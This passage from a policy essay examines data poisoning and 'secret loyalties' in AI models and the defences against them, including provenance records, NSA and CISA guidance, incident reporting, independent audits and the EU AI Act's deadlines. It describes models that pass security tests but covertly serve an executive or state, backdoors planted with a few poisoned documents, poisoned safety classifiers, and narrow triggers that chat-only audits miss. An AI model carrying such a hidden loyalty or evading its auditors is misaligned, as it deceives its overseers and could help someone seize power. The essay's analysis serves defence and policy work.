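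The essay names company leaders and states as the main suspects. Executives have access to the training systems and can override security rules. An earlier report, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, warned that the leaders of AI projects could build systems that pass security tests and later help them seize power.

There are also good reasons to doubt that such a plan would work. The essay notes that a loyalty planted nine months into a year of training would have to survive three more months of ordinary training. The attacker could plant it at the end, but companies keep updating their models after release. The essay also estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority people whom a model might secretly serve, so auditors could test for each by name. Rival companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one could be used to check another's work. The attacker would also have to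 give up some influence for secrecy, because a loyalty that rarely affects the model's behavior is harder to detect but does less damage on most days.

Forethought wrote in January 2026 that questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. But Lamerton and Roger's results, published in May, suggest that an auditor who can only chat with a model may miss a loyalty that appears only under a narrow condition. Attackers can also poison automated monitors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content.

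### The comparison with older kinds of attack

Hershkovitz compares poisoning with older ways of manipulating shared information, such as slanted editing of Wikipedia and link farms, which are groups of websites built to raise other pages in search rankings. Such attacks tend to spread once they become profitable, as spam and ransomware did.

The comparison fits commercial promotion well. If a marketing firm could show that its planted comments had made a chatbot recommend a client's water filter, other firms would probably copy the method. There is already demand, since some companies plant instructions in the memories of AI assistants.

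Attackers adapt less well when they can't tell what succeeded. The owner of a link farm can check search rankings every day, and a ransomware gang knows whether a victim has paid, but a poisoner usually has to wait for a new model to see whether an attack worked. This slow feedback makes it harder for attackers to improve their methods or sell them to others. It also hurts defenders. Email providers can improve their filters using huge numbers of real spam messages, while AI developers have very few confirmed examples of poisoned data.

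States are another exception, because an intelligence service doesn't need to make a profit. It could attack one widely used coding agent without any earlier rise in smaller attacks, so several years with few attacks would be only weak evidence that this kind of harm is unlikely.

### Provenance, reporting and audits

File hashes and provenance records would reduce harm and also make poisoning easier to count. Hashes reveal altered files, and a provenance record shows where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. An investigator who finds one poisoned document can use the record to find everything else from the same source.

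The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US National Security Agency published with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and a signed record that users can add to but not alter. They advise developers to stop and audit the data if that record fails a check before training. They also advise companies to ask suppliers to certify that datasets and models contain no known compromised data.

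Some of the agencies' advice is less useful against backdoors. They suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison, provided there are few poisoned examples. They published this five months before the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which extra clean data made little difference to whether a small number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor. The advice may still help against general damage to the model.

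The agencies acknowledge that web crawls are especially hard to protect, because no trusted original exists to compare with each page. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker with many websites could get around this rule, and the Pravda network has 88. Provenance records have a similar limit, since they can show which recipe site a comment came from but not whether a marketing firm wrote it.

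Reporting rules could reveal attacks that developers find themselves, but the US state laws on safety incidents don't cover poison that a company removes before training. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where developers and security agencies would share information about threats. This could help quickly, because many developers collect the same pages. According to ExecutiveGov, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already promotes sharing such information between agencies. But the public would still not know how common poisoning is unless somebody also published totals.

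Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples to check whether a company's filters catch them, and having outside security firms try to poison leading models. Both would help researchers estimate what share of poisoning they can detect, which they need to know to interpret a search that finds nothing.

Auditors need independence as well as access. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the only US agencies that could check government AI systems for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great power over the companies that build these systems. An audit by one of these agencies might not reassure people who suspect the government. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that an outside auditor would also need to see the training data.

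### What EU law requires in December 2026

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning and requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Neither this requirement nor the Article 10 rules on where data comes from apply yet, although Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article, presents both as existing obligations.

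The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply to them will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

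Article 15(5) will still leave gaps after those dates. It applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot that recommends water filters would not normally count as one. The article also requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", which arguably doesn't describe an executive who controls the training.

Other duties already apply. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 under *Article 113* of the Act. Developers have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess serious risks, report serious incidents to regulators and protect their models against cyberattacks. For models that were on the market before the rules took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Researchers can use the summaries to decide which sources to examine, but the summaries aren't detailed enough to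 reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

Companies whose systems generate text, pictures, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the deadline for systems released before August 2026 was 2 December 2026. The marks could help developers keep machine-written text out of their training data, but a poisoner could use a downloaded model that doesn't add them.

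The 2026 changes also strengthened the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the office now has sole authority over systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group develops both. The office can demand access to a system, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to keep data and documents the office considers necessary for an investigation. That last power could be especially useful for investigating poisoning, because nobody can trace a planted behaviour to training data that the company has deleted.
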